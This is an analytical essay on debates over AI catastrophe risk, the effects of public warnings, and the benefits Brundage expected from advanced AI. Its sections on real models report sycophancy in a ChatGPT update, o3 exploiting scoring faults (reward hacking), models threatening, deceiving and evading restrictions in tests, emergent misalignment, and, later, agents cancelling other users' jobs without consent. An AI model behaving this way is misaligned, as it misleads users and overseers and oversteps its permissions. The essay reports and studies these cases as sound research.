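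This is a serious criticism of the claim that *almost all* goals are dangerous. It does less damage to Häggström's weaker claim that a catastrophe is plausible enough to prepare for. However many goals there are, the paperclip calculation applies to any machine that plans far ahead, tries to achieve as much as possible of something, and has some chance of overcoming resistance. Companies have commercial reasons to build machines that plan ahead and achieve a lot. The most important question is whether people can build such machines without making them try to achieve as much as possible or giving them a chance of overcoming resistance. Neither the theory's supporters nor its critics have settled this.

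*A short critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* also objects that Omohundro treats AI as rational and predictable, while models such as GPT-4 and Claude have acquired new abilities suddenly and without warning. The theory was never meant to predict abilities, but the objection does point to a gap between the rational, predictable machine in the theory and the systems companies have built.

### What real models do

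Developers train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers they approve of. Whatever goals it ends up with come from that training rather than being written in by the developers. Pinker's advice is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because a company can build a system with the wrong goal and not find out until later.

OpenAI did this on a small scale in April 2025, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT partly by rewarding answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The company wanted a more helpful assistant, but it used a measure of approval that only roughly matched helpfulness. People like praise, and the new version flattered them excessively and approved of bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The episode fits the argument about fragile values, but it also fits Pinker's picture of engineers who notice a fault and fix it.

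METR reported in June 2025 that some of the best AI models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user would have wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. Pinker had expected that an intelligent machine would correctly interpret what people intended. The model did so when asked, but it had still exploited the scoring.

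Language models have also made threats, deceived people and evaded restrictions, mostly in tests. Researchers disagree about why. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal reaction to a 2026 incident with AI agents, says that instrumental convergence no longer seems theoretical. But *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that blackmail and threats come from patterns of human interaction in the enormous record of human behaviour that models learn from. Both explanations could be true of the same model. If models are imitating people, better examples should help, but if they are working out that threats are useful, the problem should grow as they get better at planning.

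Alignment training works well enough for more than a billion people to use AI, and most of their conversations with it are harmless. The training can also carry over to situations it did not cover. In 2022 OpenAI found that models it had trained to follow instructions, almost entirely in English, also followed instructions in other languages. A machine that generalised human values this easily would be much less fragile than Häggström feared.

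But bad behaviour can generalise too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving malicious advice. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was, not only how to write bad code.

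In a follow-up study later that year, OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This is encouraging, and one would expect the opposite from a machine that protects its final goal. But these models were not trying to keep their goals, and probably had no settled goals. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether people could correct a much more capable system that was trying to keep its goals.

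Good behaviour may also become harder to interpret, because a machine with harmful goals that kept a low profile would look the same as a friendly one. In 2015, John Danaher compared this with a religious answer to the problem of evil, which holds that apparently pointless suffering is not evidence against a good God because God may have reasons we can't understand. Taken to the extreme, the parallel would mean that no amount of good behaviour could reassure us. Häggström found it "highly disturbing" and did not know what to make of it.

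It is hard to test a machine that may hide its goals, and how hard depends on how well it can hide them. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that a friendly model would always pass our tests. If a harmful model would also always pass, a pass leaves the probability at 10%. If it would fail half the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. Evidence from today's models is valuable because they still make mistakes that people can catch. Researchers can also study what happens inside a model instead of relying only on what it does.

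## Should a speculative catastrophe be discussed in public at all?

Pinker and Bentley thought that talking about superintelligence could itself do harm. Pinker said at the workshop that people already have nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that another global threat might overwhelm them and make them give up on the future. Bentley worried that alarm about imaginary machines would distract people from the safety of real ones. Both arguments are about how people react to warnings, and several researchers have tested them in the last few years.

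### Despair and distraction

Psychologists call the idea behind Pinker's argument the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The idea is plausible, but Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, wrote that there was no conclusive evidence for it. Pinker went further and feared that people would stop trying altogether.

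Häggström reported that Pinker also mentioned the Millennium bug, which had not caused a global catastrophe. By his account, Pinker suggested too that people who discuss AI risk may be competing for status and research grants. Häggström compared both points to the standard arguments of climate deniers. The Millennium bug is an odd example, because programmers heeded warnings and spent years repairing old software before 2000, which may be one reason so little went wrong.

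Bentley writes that the distraction caused by alarmism could lead to deaths, because companies are already using AI where a failure can kill someone (Bentley et al.). He asks where the new road-safety tests for driverless cars are, and the new driving tests for their owners. He also wants these cars to have standard signals, so that pedestrians know when a car has detected them and it is safe to cross.

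His other fear comes from the history of AI. Extraordinary claims bring publicity, then investment and new regulation. When AI turns out less impressive than promised, the investment dries up and the regulation stifles innovation. Giménez Barbat shares part of this concern. In her foreword she warns politicians against legislating on non-existent problems, and blames exaggerated fears of superintelligence partly on an ancestral tendency to pessimism.

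Bentley's cycle is driven mostly by disappointed hopes. Investors leave when they have paid for something that does not work, and Häggström did not encourage them to expect superintelligence soon, since he said it might be centuries away or never arrive. The fear of bad regulation is more reasonable, because lawmakers could pass a law against a danger before anyone had shown that it was imaginary.

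### Häggström's reply by cases

Häggström replied that if the risk is unreal, that alone is reason not to waste time discussing it, and Pinker's argument about overwhelming the public adds nothing. If the risk is real, he argued, Pinker is recommending that we "simply ignore a threat that may kill us all". Surviving the nuclear threat and solving the climate crisis would be wonderful, but much less useful if an AI catastrophe came next. If we do not know whether the risk is real, we should discuss it openly and try to find out. Häggström added that Pinker, as a champion of Enlightenment values, ought to agree.

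He is right about the first case. The second is less simple, because silence about a real danger is a mistake only if talking about it helps. A true warning that made people despair and led nobody to do anything useful would be harmful.

On 27 October 2017, four days after publishing his reply to Pinker, Häggström wrote in a post that he had been "quietly wondering" what evidence there was that superhuman AI would not arrive within a few years. He found the usual evidence unconvincing, but he saw good reasons not to say so publicly. One was that saying a breakthrough is not imminent makes a person who discusses strange topics seem sober. Another was that there was "probably no use in creating panic" when people were unlikely to solve the alignment problem in a few years. He suggested that these reasons should perhaps have stopped him from writing the post.

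The harms of public discussion matter more when the catastrophe is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and public discussion would lower it to 9%. If the same discussion discouraged people from working on nuclear and climate threats, and so raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe there from 5% to 5.5%, it would still be worthwhile. If it raised that chance to 7%, silence would be better. These numbers are invented, but Häggström's conclusion depends on the harm being smaller than the benefit, and he cannot establish that by dividing the question into cases.

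However, people can investigate a danger without frightening the whole population. A panel of experts in Brussels is unlikely to make many people give up on the future, so Pinker's argument supports caution about mass campaigns more than it supports keeping the subject out of a parliament. Complete silence would also make it hard to act on the danger, because lawmakers who wanted to restrict a profitable technology would have to tell voters why.

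### Does it answer Bentley?

Bentley was certain that superintelligence would never exist, so his argument about distraction is as redundant for him as Pinker's argument about despair is in Häggström's first case. But it is a serious argument for someone who is unsure. A warning may or may not cause despair, but a parliamentary committee's time is definitely limited, and the time MEPs spend on superintelligence leaves less for issues such as driverless cars.

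Häggström's reply shows that a possible danger deserves some attention, but does not establish how much. To decide that, MEPs would need to know how likely and how serious each danger is, and what spending more time on it would achieve. Häggström's essay discusses two nearer dangers, mass unemployment and autonomous weapons, before superintelligence, and says that both should be taken seriously. Some measures would help with both near and distant dangers. For example, the testing and certification that Bentley wanted for driverless cars would give regulators experience they could use with more powerful systems.

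The dispute returned in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article from 2024, the question reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The article responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and seriously discuss "actual risks" instead. The phrase "actual risks" implies that extinction is not one of them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

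### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

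Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group, were these:

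| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A distraction effect would appear as a negative number, and the table has only one. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The only significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18. Judging by the p-values for the third experiment, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings of likelihood or impact by more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

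This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias, misinformation or job losses. It is weaker evidence about whether it diverts attention from them, because people who rate each danger separately can rate them all highly. Participants also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so they were probably not rating impact by how many people would suffer. Bentley was mainly concerned with what regulators and engineers do, which an experiment on newspaper readers cannot measure.

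Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had himself argued that existential risk was a distraction, addressed this gap when the results came out. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument", and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions from the work of groups that try to influence policy, but thought the fear of distraction had proved wrong for these groups too. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he said, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were unwilling to work together. The post agrees that the two concerns rarely conflict, but concedes that anyone with a fixed budget for reducing them has to choose between them. It also complains that disputes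 over AI ethics had made American politicians hostile to the word "safety".

### Do warnings make people give up?

If Pinker was right, reading a frightening article about AI should make people less willing to do anything about the risk. A master's student at Oxford tested something close to this and described the results in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risks from AI, another read one that was hopeful about solutions, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope.

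The frightening article raised the share of people who considered the existential risk extremely high from 2% in the control group to 9%. Its readers were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. The hopeful article had a similar effect. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one raised it most, though not by a significant margin, apparently because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work.

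These results count only slightly against Pinker, because people who intend to read more may not do it, and someone who feels motivated straight after an article may still despair months later. Johanna, the student, also asked readers to be cautious because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 was a harsher test, because the speaker was Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people heard him speak for 13 minutes, answer objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and take questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.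 The increase was 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so the audience did not lose interest in prevention when the forecast became gloomier. But they had chosen to attend an evening event about human extinction. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and the survey had no question about hopelessness.

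UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. Those who thought the end was near tended to support more extreme action against global threats, which included AI, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People who thought divine forces would decide the matter were less supportive of prevention, while those who felt some personal control were more willing to accept drastic measures. The survey can't show that any of these beliefs caused the attitudes. Billet also gives Pinker some support, saying that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Together with the Oxford results, this suggests that a warning is more likely to discourage people if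 they think nothing can be done.

Many people may ignore the warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages, which covered six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

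Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public against AI risks, concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than catastrophe. They explain the result partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people, and the method does not measure whether it makes anyone give up. Their example of the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped to mobilise people against nuclear weapons, shows that a frightening story about mass death can lead to action. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

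### What the public thinks

Polls find much more concern about AI when the question mentions the danger than when people have to think of it themselves. When the polling company YouGov showed 1,001 American voters the Center for AI Safety's statement in July 2023, 70% agreed with it. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls between 2023 and 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI. But Rethink Priorities reports that when the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100 in their own words, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

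Fear of extinction also competes with other worries about AI. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships, while AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Travis M. compared 16 concerns about AI in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. There is therefore little sign that talk of extinction has distracted people from present harms, as Bentley feared it would.

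However, polls can't show what effect the warnings have had. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote in a comment on Johanna's post that the group's measure of public awareness had risen from 7% to 12% between early and mid-2023. Prominent researchers were issuing warnings then, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, and either could explain the increase. Steady figures are just as ambiguous. If concern stays at 60% for two years, the warnings may have had no effect, or they may have alarmed some people while others got used to AI and stopped worrying.

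## What good did Brundage expect from advanced AI, and does it follow?

Most of Brundage's essay is about three benefits he expected once people had met his conditions: faster work, better cooperation and a life without unwanted labour. Each needs its own argument, and some of his arguments are much stronger than others.

### Competence that people can copy

In Bentley and colleagues, Brundage starts from what he calls scalable competence, a combination of properties that no earlier technology had. AI makes competence as easy to spread as other software, which anyone with a computer can copy or run faster. When engineers improve a translation program, for example, millions of users soon benefit in many pairs of languages. Human competence spreads more slowly, since training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first.

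He adds that people can in principle give a powerful AI almost any goal, which creates both risk and opportunity. He also says that AI can already outperform humans in some narrow fields and can eventually do so in general. People could therefore direct a huge number of fast, capable systems at whatever they wanted done.

Copying a program costs almost nothing, but each copy needs a computer to run on. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. One run through 74 scenarios with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. More copies do not always achieve more, either. *Worse Together* cites earlier work in which a single agent often did as well as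 a team of identical ones. Brundage is right that competence has become scalable, but how far it scales depends on the hardware available and on whether the work can be divided.

### Task expedition

Task expedition is Brundage's term for getting tasks done much faster with AI. He includes tasks that people could do themselves with enough time and money, and tasks they could not do because of limits on human memory and organisation. AI can be useful for this without matching human performance. Speech recognition in 2018 did not always perform as well as people, but it saved time for those who disliked typing.

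Faster science and engineering would have more radical effects. Brundage points out that a unit of computer hardware performs billions of operations a second, compared with hundreds for its counterpart in the brain, and that an AI can run on a great deal of hardware at once. The comparison of speeds proves less than it seems to, because a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time. If each fired only once a second, a processor performing a few billion operations a second could not keep count of the firings. His point about the amount of hardware is better, because companies can keep adding processors, whereas nobody can increase the number of neurons in a scientist's brain.

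Brundage also writes that the only clear limits on what advanced AI could achieve are those of physics, which allow much faster computers, stronger materials and cheaper energy. He doubts that even ageing is a permanent part of the human condition. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes a physicist's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. By the same estimate, engineers starting from a machine that performs 10¹⁰ would need about 250 years to reach that limit if computers kept improving at their historical exponential rate. Physics leaves enormous room for progress, as Brundage says, but limits this remote are almost no guide to what AI will achieve by 2040, since other obstacles matter much sooner.

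Mathematics has few such obstacles, since a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a fully formalised proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Paliskara and colleagues, many AI agents working together produced the result. This is a clear case of task expedition, on a problem that people had failed to solve for generations.

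Medicine is different. In February 2021 the company Insilico Medicine announced a drug candidate for a lung disease, found with the help of AI in about 18 months. The results of a trial with 71 patients were published more than four years later, and larger trials still had to follow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use clinical trials to illustrate why AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

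A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the four years shrink to two weeks, but the drug still takes just over eight years. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

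Here *p* is one third and *k* is 100, so the project is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast discovery would not improve on that. If regulators and doctors could also halve the length of the trials, the project would be about three times as fast.

Brundage's account of faster science does not mention such delays, but Kapoor and colleagues do not regard them as fixed. They criticise people who end the discussion once they have found a bottleneck, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Such delays have been short before. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. *Positive visions for AI* also suggests that regulation and the need for real-world data may delay improvements to human biology, but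 that people's willingness to pay for health could speed them up.

Adoption can take even longer than testing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Brundage also compares AI to electricity, but stresses that AI can perform a much wider range of functions. This could shorten the delay, since an AI that can write software and train staff can help with its own adoption, although it cannot give a regulator permission to approve a drug early.

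Kapoor and colleagues also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's results on checkable and open-ended tasks. When they asked leading agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that an impressive proof is poor evidence of how well AI can decide what is worth investigating. These first results don't show that the gap will last, because companies have since improved the models.

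The disagreement with Brundage is mostly about timing, and he gave no dates. If AI eventually does what he describes, science will speed up. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed suggests that this has begun in AI research. His assumption that faster work is good on balance is weaker. AI that speeds up the design of vaccines may also speed up that of pathogens, and defenders need trials and factories that attackers can do without. Brundage's condition about harmful uses is therefore hardest to meet while AI has sped up research but not yet the institutions that use it.

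### Improved coordination

Brundage's second hope is that AI could resolve conflicts in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason not to. He argues that cooperation often fails because people cannot reliably detect when someone breaks an agreement and cannot see each other's intentions. AI could help with both problems by monitoring compliance and replacing some of the people who would otherwise have to be trusted.

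The same prisoner's dilemma that could drive two countries into a race can also wreck an agreement to scrap a weapon. Each country gets 3 points if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a country that cheats alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Now suppose inspectors may catch a cheat, who then pays a penalty of 2 points. The average results for one of the countries are:

| Its choice | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
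|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat without monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| Cheat with a 30% chance of detection | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheat with an 80% chance of detection | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Cheating is still the better choice when the chance of detection is 30%. At 80%, complying is better whatever the rival does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Complying is better when *qP* is greater than 1, where *q* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty. With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%.

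Inspectors also have to avoid accusing countries that comply. If they catch 80% of cheats but wrongly accuse 40% of compliant countries, a country with a compliant rival averages 2.2 points by complying and 2.4 by cheating. Cheating is again the better choice, even though the inspectors catch the same share of cheats as before.

The formula also shows that even perfect detection doesn't deter cheating if the penalty is too small. If *P* is 0.5, a country that is certain to be caught still gets 3.5 points by cheating on a compliant rival. Brundage's example is nuclear proliferation. He mentions Iran and North Korea and proposes that AI could combine many sources of data, including pictures from small, cheap drones. This could help to find a secret enrichment plant. But North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, so other governments would have learned little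 they needed to know from better surveillance, and sanctions did not stop the tests.

Still, countries can enforce a treaty without a world police force if each would withdraw as soon as it discovered the other cheating. In the example, a country gains one extra point from a year of secret cheating but loses two for each later year without the treaty. If cheating would be detected early, a country that cares about the future does better to comply. Monitoring would therefore help most with agreements that both sides want to keep but neither trusts the other to observe.

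### Surveillance that nobody watches

Brundage acknowledges that governments have abused surveillance, and his answer is to have AI systems handle the data instead of people. An intelligence agency employee may be tempted to look up an enemy or a former partner, but auditors could check an AI system's code to make sure that no human saw data they were not allowed to see. Ben Garfinkel, whom Brundage thanks for comments, explored the same possibility in a 2018 talk on how surveillance could bring greater benefits without greater drawbacks.

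Brundage goes further by suggesting that even the AI might not see the data. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. As a toy example, suppose Anna hides the numbers 5 and 7 by adding a secret 100 to each. She sends 105 and 107 to a computer, which adds them and returns 212. Anna subtracts 200 to get 12, and the computer never receives her original numbers. Real schemes are much harder to break and allow multiplication, so they can run a suitably designed neural network.

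Brundage cites Trask's *Safe crime detection* (2017), which proposed surveillance that would invade the privacy of criminals and terrorists only. Trask built a prototype that detected spam. In *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*, Bowditch and colleagues (2020) tried a case closer to the real use, in which an imagined government agency wanted to find messages supporting Islamic State without collecting citizens' messages. The schemes they reviewed could run a trained model, but more complex machine learning was impractical without substantial delay. The Alan Turing Institute's *Homomorphic Encryption* notes that encrypted data still takes up much more memory, and that calculations add noise that takes a lot of computation to remove.

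Faster computers may overcome these difficulties, but not the problem of false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It will produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Nearly everyone whose messages the police then decrypt will be innocent. A spam filter with the same error rates would be excellent, because spam is common and a mistake does little harm.

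Encryption also doesn't protect against a government that decides what the detector should look for. The same system could find people planning a peaceful protest. Brundage himself feared an authoritarian state that could be worldwide and harder to resist than any before it. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) gives reasons to take that danger seriously, including AI's ability to process huge amounts of data in real time and make decisions without human intervention. It recommends that researchers prioritize privacy, AI whose workings people can understand, and tools users can defend themselves with.

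Brundage does not mention that his safeguard makes this danger worse. Taking people out of surveillance removes those who might refuse to carry it out as well as those who would abuse it. In November 1989 the officer in charge of a crossing at the Berlin Wall opened the gate without orders because he would not use force against the crowd. An automated border would have no officer to make that choice. *A survey of the potential long term impacts of AI* treats cooperation and power as separate areas in which AI could do good or harm. Brundage's proposal falls into both, since any system that can enforce an agreement on everyone gives great power to whoever controls it.

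### What happens when AI agents share

People now have AI agents that act for them, so researchers can test whether such agents coordinate well. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents with different users a shared resource that could not satisfy everyone. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 92 jobs done overnight, which would take 288 million tokens, but they had a budget of 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues compared these agents, which could message each other, with a single coordinating agent that received all the requests and acted for everyone.

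The coordinator did better in all four settings. For the two Claude models, the results in three of them were:

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
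| Clinic appointments | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the first two settings, the percentages compare the value of the finished work with the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who lost their slot. In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

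The agents failed in different ways. When Sonnet 5 teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

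Simple rules helped a lot. One rule stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With that rule, 73% of the Opus 5 bookings that had previously failed honoured the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it. In the clinic, explicit instructions on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, well above the coordinator's. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when they were given a leader that ranked jobs by value.

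Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested whether correct information is enough. Their agents each had to get a job done on one of two servers. In the final round of one experiment, nine jobs remained. Server A, which had just recovered from a failure, could process six, and server B could process two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

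min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

At most eight jobs can be completed, for instance with seven agents at A and two at B. The researchers showed every agent a record proving that A was working again. In all 24 runs in which Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had also been told how A could recover, all nine chose A, so six jobs were completed and B went unused. Any one agent would have done better at B, where success was certain, than at A, where its chance was six in nine. They all chose A because identical copies with identical information tend to make the same choice. In two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread the requests and increased the number of completed jobs.

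Brundage did not foresee this drawback of scalable competence. Copies can be well informed and still get in each other's way by making the same choice. His proposals rely mainly on better information about who is doing what, but the agents in these experiments also needed rules or a way to divide up the work.

The results do not refute Brundage's view. Neither team compared the agents with groups of people, who also overbook clinics and rush to the same queue. The agents were not negotiating treaties, and better instructions removed much of the gap. The most troubling implication is that if cooperation works best when one AI acts for everyone, people could improve coordination by handing many decisions to a single system. Whoever ran that system would then have the concentrated power that Brundage wanted to avoid.

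### The leisure society

Like Häggström, Brundage holds that thought is a physical process that computers can eventually simulate, and he adds that robots could do physical work. He concludes that people could in principle automate every job and probably will at some point, but he takes no position on when. Boucher called a job-free society an extreme prediction when he introduced the collection, although Häggström also accepted it as a long-run possibility.

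Technical ability does not determine how society would use it, and Brundage lists several possibilities. Governments might pay everyone a basic income. Citizens might decide that needing to work is good for people and ban the automation of certain jobs. Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Or there might be a leisure society, in which nobody has to work to live well and people spend their time on what they find rewarding in itself, such as art, learning, games, friends and raising children. Brundage claims only that a leisure society could be extremely valuable, not that it is the most likely outcome or the right one.

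Brundage suggests that, at a minimum, advanced AI could make everyone's life as good as the best human life so far, since physics sets no clear limit to providing that standard of living on a large scale. Where cheap goods were not enough, virtual reality and artificial companions could supply almost any experience. This is convincing for food, housing and medicine, but less so for things that are valuable because few people have them or because others depend on us. Only one person can be the first to prove a theorem, and a doctor whose patients would do just as well without her has lost something that a higher income cannot replace.

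In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that growing wealth would greatly reduce working hours. Brundage (2015), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, observed that Keynes was impressively accurate about growth but wrong about leisure. He cited three explanations from Robert and Edward Skidelsky: people enjoy some of their work, they face social and economic pressure to work, and their desires are insatiable.

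Keynes was predicting what workers would choose, but under full automation their choice would matter less. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for a dollar, no employer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than that, however much the person wants the job. That would make leisure much easier to predict than it was for Keynes, but not whether people would have the income to enjoy it. Laws or customers' preferences could still preserve some jobs, as Brundage's list shows. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) is therefore wrong to call it almost a tautology that no jobs will remain if AI can do everything better than people. But laws and preferences would have to preserve a great many jobs for most people to earn a living from them.

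### Jobs and labour's share of income

So far, the evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

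Both studies cover a period before AI agents became good at long tasks. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one product, Claude Code, would write more than 20% of the changes to public software projects on GitHub by the end of 2026. Findings from 2024 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what happens next. Still, a 20% share would not mean that a fifth of programmers had lost their jobs, because cheaper software may lead people to order more of it.

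Labour's share of income, the part of what an economy produces that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, matters as much as the number of jobs. In American businesses outside farming, it fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been falling for most of this century, so AI cannot be the main cause. But the decline shows that output can grow for decades while workers' share of it shrinks.

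Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 55 and owners 45. Automation triples output to 300, but the workers' share falls to 10%, so they receive 30, down from 55, and the owners receive 270. A 10% tax on the owners' income would raise 27 units and bring the workers up to 57, slightly more than they had before. Full automation could therefore make everyone better off with modest redistribution.

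Governments might not impose the tax, however. Workers have won higher wages and public pensions partly because they could strike, and people whose labour nobody needs lose that leverage. Brundage wrote in his earlier paper that AI could equalise society by helping those with the least time and money, or deepen inequality if the rich and powerful monopolised it. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the second outcome is built into the goal of replacing people. They think autonomous systems that outperform humans tend to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite, and that developers should instead build AI that extends human creativity and cooperation.

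Brundage's 2018 essay assumes that people have avoided an undue concentration of wealth. That assumption contains most of what he needs to show to support his leisure society. Advanced AI would supply the abundance, but people without jobs would also need a secure claim on it. They would be wise to establish that claim while employers still need them.

### The welfare of the machines

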